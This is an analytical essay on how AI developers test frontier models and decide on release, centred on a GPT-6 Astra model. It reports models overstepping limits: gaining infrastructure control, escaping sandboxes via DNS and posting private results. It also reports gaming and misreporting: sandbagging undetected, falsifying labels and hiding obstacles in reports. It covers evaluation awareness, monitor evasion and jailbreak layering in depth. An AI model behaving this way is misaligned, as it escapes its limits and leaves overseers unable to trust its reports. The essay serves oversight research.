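There is experimental evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes removing a model's reasoning about being in a test. Covert behaviour then increased, so some of the good behaviour had evidently depended on the model's belief that it was being tested.

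Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that takes a network for a simulation may attack it because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation during AISI's exercises, and AISI doesn't yet know how far this influenced the attacks. Anthropic tested this explanation on one of its own incidents by editing the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. So, at least for Mythos 5, it isn't safe to assume that a model attacks only because it believes it is in a simulation.

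A misaligned model can hide its propensities by behaving well in a test, and a model can hide its capabilities by sandbagging. Sandbagging can be mild, as when a model puts less effort into work it is reluctant to do. Mowshowitz thinks this mild form clearly exists to some extent and is harder to catch than a deliberate plan to underperform.

### The checks and what they miss

Developers use several checks for hidden underperformance and unspoken awareness.

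| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a sample of transcripts | Stated intentions, strange errors, disguised refusals | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Comparing saved versions from training | A sudden drop in a score that had been rising | An ability the model hid in every version |
| Testing a helpful-only version | Poor results caused by reluctance or safety training | A tendency that both versions share |
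| Inspecting activity inside the model | Recognition that the model never mentions | Patterns that researchers don't yet know how to find |

An AI model that reads the transcripts also has to be trustworthy. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found that some frontier models in simulated high-stakes jobs covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of an Apollo test. That rate is very low, but a grader may process far more than 10,000 transcripts, and its deliberate errors would not be random.

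Comparisons between model versions are most informative when combined. If the final model scores lower on a biology test than an earlier checkpoint did, but the helpful-only version doesn't, safety training is the likely cause. If all three score lower than the previous model, the new model may be worse at the task or may have learned early in training to underperform, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

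Looking inside the model is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on what the model writes or does. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and found that the model was recognising some tests and adjusting its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning. Researchers can also suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. But suppressing the signal may also make the model less capable, which could itself cause worse behaviour.

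Written reasoning has become weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that the model can conceal reasoning that a hard task requires, so the problem may be mostly limited to simpler tasks.

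OpenAI would therefore have trouble making Anthropic's Claim 1 for Astra. It responds that a model's underlying alignment is the main protection and monitoring is an additional layer. This ordering is reasonable, but it relies more on the behavioural tests, and a model that can hide misbehaviour is the kind most likely to pass them despite being misaligned.

### Are the good results an artefact?

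Critics argue that developers claim more for their alignment tests than the evidence supports. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examines what it calls reliability claims, in which a developer or outside evaluator says that its assessment would have found a dangerous tendency if there were one. Anthropic made such a claim about Mythos Preview with moderate confidence. Redwood argues that neither of the two usual kinds of evidence for these claims is strong. Capability evaluations measure how well a model can hide something when asked. In auditing games, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it.

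Redwood adds that coherent misaligned goals may survive training only in a model that can hide them, since training would otherwise remove them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has such goals and a 5% chance that it has covert capabilities strong enough to hide them. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. If the goals occur only in models that can hide them, the chance of both is 5%, or 20 times as high. Treating "it probably has no bad goals" and "it probably couldn't hide them" as separate layers of protection would then be a mistake.

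Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It concluded that, given the short time and the high rate of evaluation awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. UK AISI had found no sabotage of research in its tests of three earlier Claude models, but it had warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

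OpenAI's best reply comes from the replayed tasks. When it left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of test awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags. The replays are also fairly realistic. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it picked the replay 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra may be better at noticing the difference, however.

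This reply covers awareness that a model expresses, but not silent awareness. Silent awareness or weaker monitoring could explain the whole gap between 73 flags and 34 only if it hid more than half of the severe actions that would otherwise have been flagged for Astra, and none of GPT-5.6 Sol's. That seems unlikely, because many of these actions, such as deleting data, are visible without any written reasoning. Astra probably overreaches less than its predecessor in ordinary coding work.

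The decoy test also counts against the simplest version of the critics' case, since suspicion of a trap doesn't reliably produce good behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about how the decoys had been set up and still attacked. Astra didn't attack, and its reasoning about the test was largely about whether the task was impossible by design.

Anthropic replies that models' awareness of being tested only partly undermines its assessment, and that it has other evidence, including how models behave in monitored internal use. Internal use is valuable because it isn't a constructed scenario, and a model has less reason to mistake it for one. Mowshowitz accepts its value but thinks that awareness undermines the tests much more if a model really is dangerously misaligned. He seems right, because an aligned model has no misalignment to hide when it recognises a test, so awareness makes the tests least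 reliable for the models they are meant to detect.

The critics therefore have the stronger argument about severe, hidden misalignment, while the developers' evidence is fairly good for everyday overreach. More tests of the same kind won't add much evidence about severe, hidden misalignment. OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, and it has promised to explain its approach. Readers of later system cards can check whether OpenAI states that limit as a number and whether it set the limit before measuring the next model.

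## From test results to a decision on training, use and release

OpenAI had mixed evidence when it had to decide whether to release GPT-6 Astra. The model stayed within its limits far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was harder to monitor. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version had also gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not notice immediately. No formula combines findings like these, so people have to decide how much each one counts, and then whether the safeguards are good enough.

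### Where judgement replaces rules

Parts of OpenAI's process follow fixed rules. A score above a preset level triggers a closer look, a High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development as well. But the company uses judgement to turn scores into a rating and to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Some judgement is unavoidable. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it considers how methodologically sound each evaluation is, which is better than counting a flawed test and a good one equally. But a holistic judgement can accommodate almost any result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the Preparedness Framework's sections on safeguards mostly don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the text, though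 a company can still hold itself to a higher standard than it has written down.

OpenAI says it incorporates "appropriate" safety margins when it accepts residual risk, but it doesn't give their size. A developer could calculate a margin from data. Suppose a model scores 52 on a test with a cut-off of 60, the margin of error is 5 points, and better tools and prompts have added up to 6 points to earlier models' scores in the year after release. With a safety margin of 11 points, the model could reach 63, so the developer shouldn't treat it as safely below the cut-off.

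### The "cannot rule out" rule

If assessors can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the precautionary rule is to act as if it has. OpenAI gives this rule as its example of a safety margin, and Anthropic has followed it in biology. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was already assuming new models could pose a High risk.

The reasoning is a comparison of two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, L the expected loss from leaving a capable model without the stronger safeguards, and C the cost of applying them needlessly. Precaution is the better choice when

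p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

Precaution makes sense at any probability above about 2% if the loss is 50 times the cost, but only above 20% if the loss is four times the cost.

Nobody can completely rule out a capability, so the rule must rely on some probability low enough to ignore, which neither company states. A developer could therefore demand much stronger evidence of a capability when the safeguards are burdensome than when they are easy to apply. For the High level in biology, OpenAI already had safeguards in place, so precaution required little extra work. For the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI still applied the rule even though precaution meant stopping work, which suggests that it takes the rule seriously.

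Precaution also does little to persuade others. In its explanation of version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity", in which its biology results don't strongly support a conclusion of either low or high risk. Anthropic can add safeguards anyway, but it has a much weaker case for asking competitors or governments to act.

### Testing whether the safeguards suffice

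OpenAI assesses capabilities and safeguards in separate internal reports, and both inform the recommendation on release, according to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The safeguards for Astra had to cover both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model.

To measure protection against malicious users, OpenAI ran cyber jailbreak tests, in which testers try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement but would still be far too many if refusals were the only protection. OpenAI also uses classifiers, including some that examine activity inside the model, and investigates suspicious accounts afterwards.

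The chance that an attempt gets past two layers is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed)

Suppose the classifiers stop 95% of all attempts (an invented figure). If they also stop 95% of the attempts that get past the model's refusals, about 0.4% of all attempts (8.5% × 5%) get through both layers. But the same trick, such as disguising a request as routine bug fixing, may defeat both.

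In every row below, the classifiers miss 5% of attempts overall. The last column assumes that each blocked attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker's account banned.

| Share the classifiers miss once refusals have failed | Attempts that get through both | At least one success in 100 attempts, without bans | Success before a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent layers) | 0.4% | 35% | 4% |
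| 30% | 2.6% | 92% | 21% |
| 59% (greatest possible overlap) | 5% | 99% | 34% |

If the layers' failures overlap as much as possible, about 12 times as many attempts get through as when the layers fail independently. It's therefore not enough to test each layer on its own and multiply the results. Developers can measure the overlap by collecting the jailbreaks that defeat the refusals and running those through the classifiers. Bans help a lot, even when the chance of one is small, though a determined attacker can open new accounts.

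An average can also hide the worst case. A 91.5% refusal rate might mean that every jailbreak works 8.5% of the time, or that a few methods work almost every time and the rest never do. The second is much worse, because attackers share what works. OpenAI uses automated attacks to look for such "universal" jailbreaks and retests the ones it has already found. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November paper in which Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

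When a model takes unauthorized actions, response time matters as well as detection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing alerts within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. This applies the "cannot rule out" rule to an incident and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The monitoring requires substantial computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used by the activity it covers.

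### The Astra decision, by date

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability; paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security controls |
| August 18 | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted that run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
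| September 3 | Began a limited release |

OpenAI acted on the first doubts. It reached its conclusion the night before the August 7 announcement and immediately extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including training. On August 18, many Astra tasks were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems, and safety and alignment work had priority. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that people could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took.

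OpenAI restarted the large run four days before the formal rating, but it had been applying stricter controls since August 7 on the assumption that Astra might be Critical. The evidence for restarting is a bigger weakness than the timing. On August 18, OpenAI wanted to use smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Two weeks later, it said it had restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. In that statement, it didn't report what the smaller runs found or what result would have kept the large run on hold.

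OpenAI released Astra widely but restricted its most dangerous uses. It started with a small set of organisations and added paying subscribers over the following days. The widely available version can review code for security flaws but refuses to write working attacks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. Approved defenders could apply for more access.

OpenAI had designed its new training controls so that one compromised task or service would not be enough to reach the internet. But on September 20, an agent in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that OpenAI stopped the work only after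 two and a half hours. If the alert had the highest priority, as it presumably should have, staff took about five times as long as the August rule allowed.

Monitoring worked as a backup when isolation failed, but the isolation had a single point of failure that OpenAI had meant to remove. After the failure, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers. The company can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but this helps only if someone gives the instruction promptly. The more important change is therefore that work stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

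### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model went beyond its assigned tasks and didn't reliably report to users what work it had done. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites this as a case where the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Behavioural faults like these need a different remedy from dangerous abilities. OpenAI could deal with much of GPT-6 Astra's cyber risk by restricting who gets the most dangerous help. Restricting access helps much less with a model that oversteps its instructions, because the model may do so even when the user is trustworthy. Monitoring can stop some of these actions, but a developer that relies on it is using its last layer of protection to make up for a known fault in the first, the model's own behaviour.

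GPT-6.2 Astra makes it harder to tell which test results OpenAI considers acceptable. It scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work. This sounds like a form of the honesty problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI is still investigating the cause. The problem may well be much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, but readers can't tell unless OpenAI publishes both models' scores and a cut-off. Mowshowitz adds that if models are getting better at recognising tests, similar scores suggest that alignment is getting worse.

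GPT-6.2 also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early testing. Infobae reports that OpenAI responded by making the model refuse a wider range of high-risk requests, which made it less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work. This is a reasonable trade-off for a Critical model. The developer should then test the adjusted model on jailbreaks that weren't used for tuning, since good results on the old ones may only show that the developer fixed those.

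### Separate gates for training, internal use and release

Under the process that OpenAI described in November 2026, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment, without live internet during training | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can catch misbehaviour; misuse classifiers in place |
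| Internal use | The internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Broader safety tests, automated attacks on safeguards, outside testing of the most capable models, review of alerts from internal use |
| External release | Many more users, tasks and systems | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse | |

OpenAI uses different protections during training and internal use because the risks differ. During training, it doesn't yet trust alignment to prevent harm, so it restricts what the model can access. Employees can't use a model for real work under those restrictions, so for internal use the company has to rely more on the model's own behaviour.

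The check before internal use is especially important because a model can cause serious harm without being publicly released. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that an employee could misuse a version without safeguards, and that a misaligned model could quietly corrupt the research used to build its successors.

Even good tests can miss new kinds of failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not caught. Transformer reports that the model got onto the internet and posted benchmark results publicly, despite instructions to keep them private. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Internal use can therefore reveal new failures that have real consequences,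 which is a strong reason to begin it with few users, narrow permissions and full monitoring.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that any frontier reinforcement learning run should continue only if it has structured safety documentation, which would ideally amount to a safety case.

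For a training run, the top claim might be that the run is very unlikely to cause severe harm outside the company. The developer could support it by arguing that the model is unlikely to attack outside systems, that it couldn't reach them if it tried, and that staff would stop it in time if it did reach them. Each of these claims needs its own evidence and an account of what would defeat it. The September 20 incident would count directly against the claim that the model couldn't reach outside systems. Because the response was slow, the incident would also count partly against the claim that staff would stop the model in time.

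OpenAI's guidelines so far are closer to a list of good practices than to an argument of this kind. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include:

- removing opportunities for models to earn rewards by cheating;
- setting limits on test awareness above which training can't continue;
- keeping models' written reasoning hidden from automated graders, so that models don't learn to disguise it;
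- attacking the training environment with saved versions of the model to find weaknesses;
- storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

The guidelines are useful sources of evidence, but a developer could follow all of them and still not have shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also cover only reinforcement learning, so decisions on internal use and release need separate safety cases. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new abilities emerge with each generation. That's a fair reason to have less confidence in a safety case's conclusion, but developers should still write one.

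### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the commitment had implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic's main argument is that if it pauses and others don't, less careful developers may take the lead, and Anthropic loses its ability to do safety research. It also considers some safeguards it had planned for later models impossible for one company to achieve, and cites a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". A threshold that triggers a pause also gives a company a reason not to admit reaching it.

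Anthropic's new policy keeps the existing protections and recommends stronger measures for the whole industry. Anthropic also added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding.

Critics reply that governments and competitors would have to take notice if Anthropic paused work, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying a release would probably attract much less attention. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding transparency, and they argue that a company that believes in the competition problem should push harder for regulation. They still came to see the change fairly favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would really pause and think the company should be honest about this.

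The honesty argument is a good reason to correct a misleading promise, but Anthropic could have replaced that promise with a narrower one that it would keep. OpenAI's halts in August and September 2026 show that a leading developer can stop important work for weeks, but they don't show that a company could withstand stopping for a year. Anthropic's argument is strongest for pauses of that length. A pledge to pause for a limited time after specified incidents would have avoided much of the problem.

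### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's old pledge always allowed exceptions. The first version let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version also let it do so if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the current policy, Anthropic starts with weaker measures and adds the stronger ones if other developers do too or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards when there is strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable.

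OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a competitor has released a dangerous model with poor safeguards, attackers can already get much of the help they want, so almost any further release will seem to add little. Several developers can reason this way in turn. If each of five releases adds 10% to the existing risk, the total rises by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), even though each company can truthfully call its own contribution small. The public announcement condition is more useful because it lets outsiders challenge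 the claim that the risks have changed.

### Telling a decision from a justification

The order of events is the easiest thing for a reader to check. A developer that publishes its criteria before it has the results can't adjust the criteria to suit the model. OpenAI partly did this in August when it named the kinds of evidence it wanted before restarting its large run, but it did not publish a pass mark. The two days between Astra's rating and its release prove little either way, since most of the work came earlier.

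A change to the rules deserves a closer look when a model is near the old threshold, though revision alone isn't suspicious. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared early commitments to a minimum viable product and suggested that critics ask how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions they list. He later led the work on Anthropic's new policy. A stricter check is to apply both the old and the new rule to the same model. Anthropic, for example, used to promise that once a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It dropped both that threshold and that promise, so a model could now pass the old threshold without triggering any special duty. Applying the old rule as well would show whether one has.

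It also helps to know whether a developer's process has ever led to an inconvenient decision. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that its process can, because holding back a finished model is costly. A developer that has never delayed a release may simply have had good models, but its approvals are weaker evidence of safety.

Developers should be willing to reverse a decision when new evidence undermines it. OpenAI says it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold, and publishing them would be an easy way to earn trust. For Astra, one such condition would be a widely shared jailbreak that defeats both the refusals and the classifiers at once. OpenAI could state in advance how quickly it would restrict access if that happened.

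## Writing the published report

Outsiders see very little of the evidence behind a developer's decision to release a model, so they depend on the published report to learn what the tests showed and why the developer went ahead. If the report is poor, they can't tell whether the assessment was careful.

### Which document is which

Developers write several documents that are easy to confuse. A safety framework contains a company's general rules, while a system card covers one release and usually includes much that is unrelated to catastrophic risk. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, also covers conversations about self-harm, protections for teenagers, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads.

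In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a model card with general information about Gemini 3 Pro and a separate Frontier Safety Framework report. In the framework report, the company went through its risk areas and said whether the model had reached each critical capability level. Readers who care only about severe risks therefore have less to search through.

Anthropic published its first full risk report, covering all its models, in February 2026 and its second in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the usual interval between reports as three to six months. These reports can include models that are never released to the public. The August report covers Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which Anthropic plans to use only internally. A system card would not have disclosed Model 2, because system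 cards are written for model releases.

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must also submit a model report to the European Commission. This report may well be the fullest account of a model's risks, but it's mostly confidential, so only officials can check it.

### What the law requires

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | AI Act duties since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
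| General policy | A safety and security framework | A published framework, with a yearly review | A published framework |
| Contents of the report on a model | The model's behaviour, risk analysis, tests, safeguards, outside reports, and why the remaining risk is acceptable | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps under the framework | Close to California's |
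| When | By the time the model enters the EU market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report; regular updates for the most capable models | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | Close to California's |
| Who sees it | The Commission's AI Office; the public gets a summary where this helps to assess or reduce risk | The public; a state emergency office also gets confidential summaries about internal use | The public; a new state office oversees developers |

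SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but developers must still meet the AI Act duties it covers. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The EU's Code requires a developer to justify accepting the remaining risk, describe its safety margins, and name the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer also has to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples would help outside readers a great deal, but developers only have to send them to the AI Office. California mostly requires a summary, and a developer could probably comply with a page or two saying which assessments it made, what it concluded and whether outsiders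 took part.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The rule is sensible, but it gives cautious lawyers a reason to cut specific claims from a report, because vague claims are harder to prove false.

### The parts, in writing order

A reader should be able to follow the report's reasoning from the feared harm to the decision without guessing at any step. The report and the biology test in the examples below are invented.

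| Part | Vague version | Version a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | "We tested the model." | "We tested the release version and a helpful-only version. Red-teamers used a checkpoint from three weeks earlier." |
| Threat model | "The model could be misused in biology." | "A novice tries to grow a known pathogen and gets stuck when an experiment fails." |
| Threshold | "We look for dangerous capabilities." | "The model reaches the threshold if it gets at least one in five such novices past that point." |
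| Test design | "Experts wrote the test." | "Biologists wrote 120 short-answer questions about failed experiments and marked the answers without knowing who gave them." |
| Elicitation | "We made strong efforts." | "We tried five prompts, with web search and 200,000 tokens per question. The score was still rising slightly at the limit." |
| Results | "It scored 46%." | "It averaged 46% over ten runs (95% interval 37% to 55%)." |
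| Baselines | "This is below expert level." | "Twenty biologists with two hours and internet access averaged 50%." |
| Safeguards | "We have robust safeguards." | "The classifiers stopped 97 of 100 jailbreaks that had got past the model's refusals." |
| Reasoning | "On balance, the risk is acceptable." | "The interval includes the expert average, so we can't rule out the threshold and will apply the stronger safeguards." |
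| Limitations | "No test is perfect." | "Nobody used the model in a laboratory, and it mentioned being tested in 8% of its answers." |
| What would change the conclusion | "We will keep monitoring." | "We would restrict access within a day if a jailbreak defeated both layers." |

The writers can draft everything down to elicitation, and also the last row, before anyone runs the test.

The report's list of model versions needs to include every version customers can buy. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, so readers had to work out how far the results applied to the stronger product. The report also needs to identify the versions behind any comparison scores, because OpenAI's figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

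A limitation is most useful when it describes a specific way the conclusion could be wrong. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* lists four for misalignment: models may be better at hiding things than the company believes, their abilities may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and some narrow forms of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It considered them tolerable for that model but said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

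A limitation should also affect the conclusion. Mowshowitz complains that at several points in the August report, Anthropic essentially concedes his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. Writers can avoid this by stating next to each limitation how much it changes their estimate, even if the change is very small.

### STREAM, applied to one test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard covers only how well a developer reports a test, so a weak test can do well against it if the developer describes the test fully.

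Astra fell below the cut-off on ProtocolQA, the test of laboratory protocols. McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI's open-ended version as an example of a modified public benchmark. They accept that such changes can improve a test but say outsiders can't follow them without good documentation. The table compares the GPT-6 Astra card's account of ProtocolQA with the standard.

| STREAM criterion | Met? | What OpenAI reports |
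|---|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | | |
| Capability and threat model | Yes | Troubleshooting, a likely bottleneck for novices |
| Results that would rule the capability in or out | Partly | A 54% cut-off, as a sign and not proof |
| Sample question and answer | No | |
| **Construction and grading** | | |
| Number of questions | Yes | 108 |
| Question type and scoring | Yes | Open-ended, percentage correct |
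| Origin and checking of the grading rules | No | |
| The grader, the grading process, and agreement with other graders (three criteria) | No | |
| **Elicitation** | | |
| Exact model version | Partly | The model's name, but no checkpoint |
| Active safeguards | Yes | The model could refuse, and OpenAI adjusts for this |
| Elicitation methods | Partly | The refusal adjustment, but not the prompts |
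| **Performance** | | |
| Representative score | Yes | 41.4% |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | No | |
| Alternative conditions | Partly | 45.4% with refusals counted as correct, but no helpful-only result |
| **Human baseline** | | |
| Who took part and how OpenAI recruited them | Partly | 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience |
| Their scores, and how their test differed | Partly | The cut-off derived from their scores |
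| How OpenAI got their best performance | No | |
| **Interpretation** | | |
| Conclusion tied to the evidence | Yes | High, as a precaution, based on all four tests |
| What would prove the conclusion wrong | Partly | Further laboratory studies might change it |
| Forecast of near-term performance | No | |
| Time allowed for interpreting the results | No | |
| Disagreements about the results | No | |

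On this reading, OpenAI fully meets 6 of the 23 applicable criteria, partly meets 7 and misses 10. Another reader might well judge a few of the partly met criteria differently.

The missing grading details matter most, because strict grading is one possible reason for Astra's oddly low score. A forecast would be nice to have, but it wouldn't change how readers interpret the score. OpenAI could also easily add error bars, since it already reports 95% confidence intervals for its jailbreak tests in the same card.

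Some biology questions are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers share such questions with an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. A sample question from ProtocolQA would not need this, because the original benchmark is already public.

Poor reporting is common well beyond biology. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the token limit. When a developer and an outsider had reported the same test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Actual reporting may be slightly better, because the analysis relies on shared databases and counts any setting not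 entered there as missing.

These settings seem to affect results. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Readers can rarely make this comparison, because 98% of model-benchmark pairs had only one source.

### How developers' reports compare

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a useful comparison because it assesses other organisations' models. Version 1.5 of its risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 models (seven open and six proprietary) from ten developers. A developer's system card seldom covers so many competitors.

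The table also lists Meta's model card for Llama 4 and xAI's for Grok 4. The examples from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI date from 2025. All three companies have since released newer models, and their later reports may be fuller.

| Document | Length | Tests and numbers | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | A long web page with appendices | Dozens of tests, with scores and many cut-offs | A case for each rating; mostly judgement on whether the safeguards suffice |
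| Anthropic, Risk Report (August 2026) | 186 pages | Test results, incident counts and internal data | Numbered claims on misalignment; less formal on other risks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Short | Selected results for each risk area | A verdict on each critical level, with brief reasons |
| Meta, Llama 4 (April 2025) | A few paragraphs on severe risks | Kinds of test, but no scores | Little beyond the conclusion |
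| xAI, Grok 4 (August 2025) | A few pages | Benchmark scores, some with human baselines | Brief |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (February 2026) | Over 40 pages | 13 models; updates in five of seven risk areas | Findings and possible remedies, but no release decision |

OpenAI gives the most test results, which helps readers who doubt a score and need to know the number of questions, the cut-off and the amount of compute allowed. Anthropic gives the most explicit argument, so readers who doubt a decision can see which claims it depends on.

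Liu and colleagues don't have to justify a release, so they have less reason to make a model look safe. But they chose models that were available by January 31, 2026, and an outside laboratory can't normally get helpful-only versions or unreleased models. Version 1.5 updates five of the seven risk areas, but not biological and chemical weapons. One paragraph lists Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral among the model families tested, but none of them appears in the table of 13 models. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier version.

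Anthropic's August report best shows what a long report can include. More than a third of its pages cover misalignment, including definitions, a claim-by-claim argument and an appendix on monitoring. Near the front, it lists changes to the company's policy since the previous report, so a reader can see that Anthropic has reworded two thresholds. Anthropic also assesses both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add given that other companies' models exist.

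The detail about Model 2 shows why a report needs more than one summary number. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the company's version of a general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Readers who saw only the index would probably mistake Model 2 for a routine update and miss what appears to be a substantial advance in the work that could speed up AI development.

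Anthropic's 186-page report has no chapter on cyberattacks, although ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds that cybersecurity drives many of the report's changes. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to warrant one, but still finds the exclusion odd.

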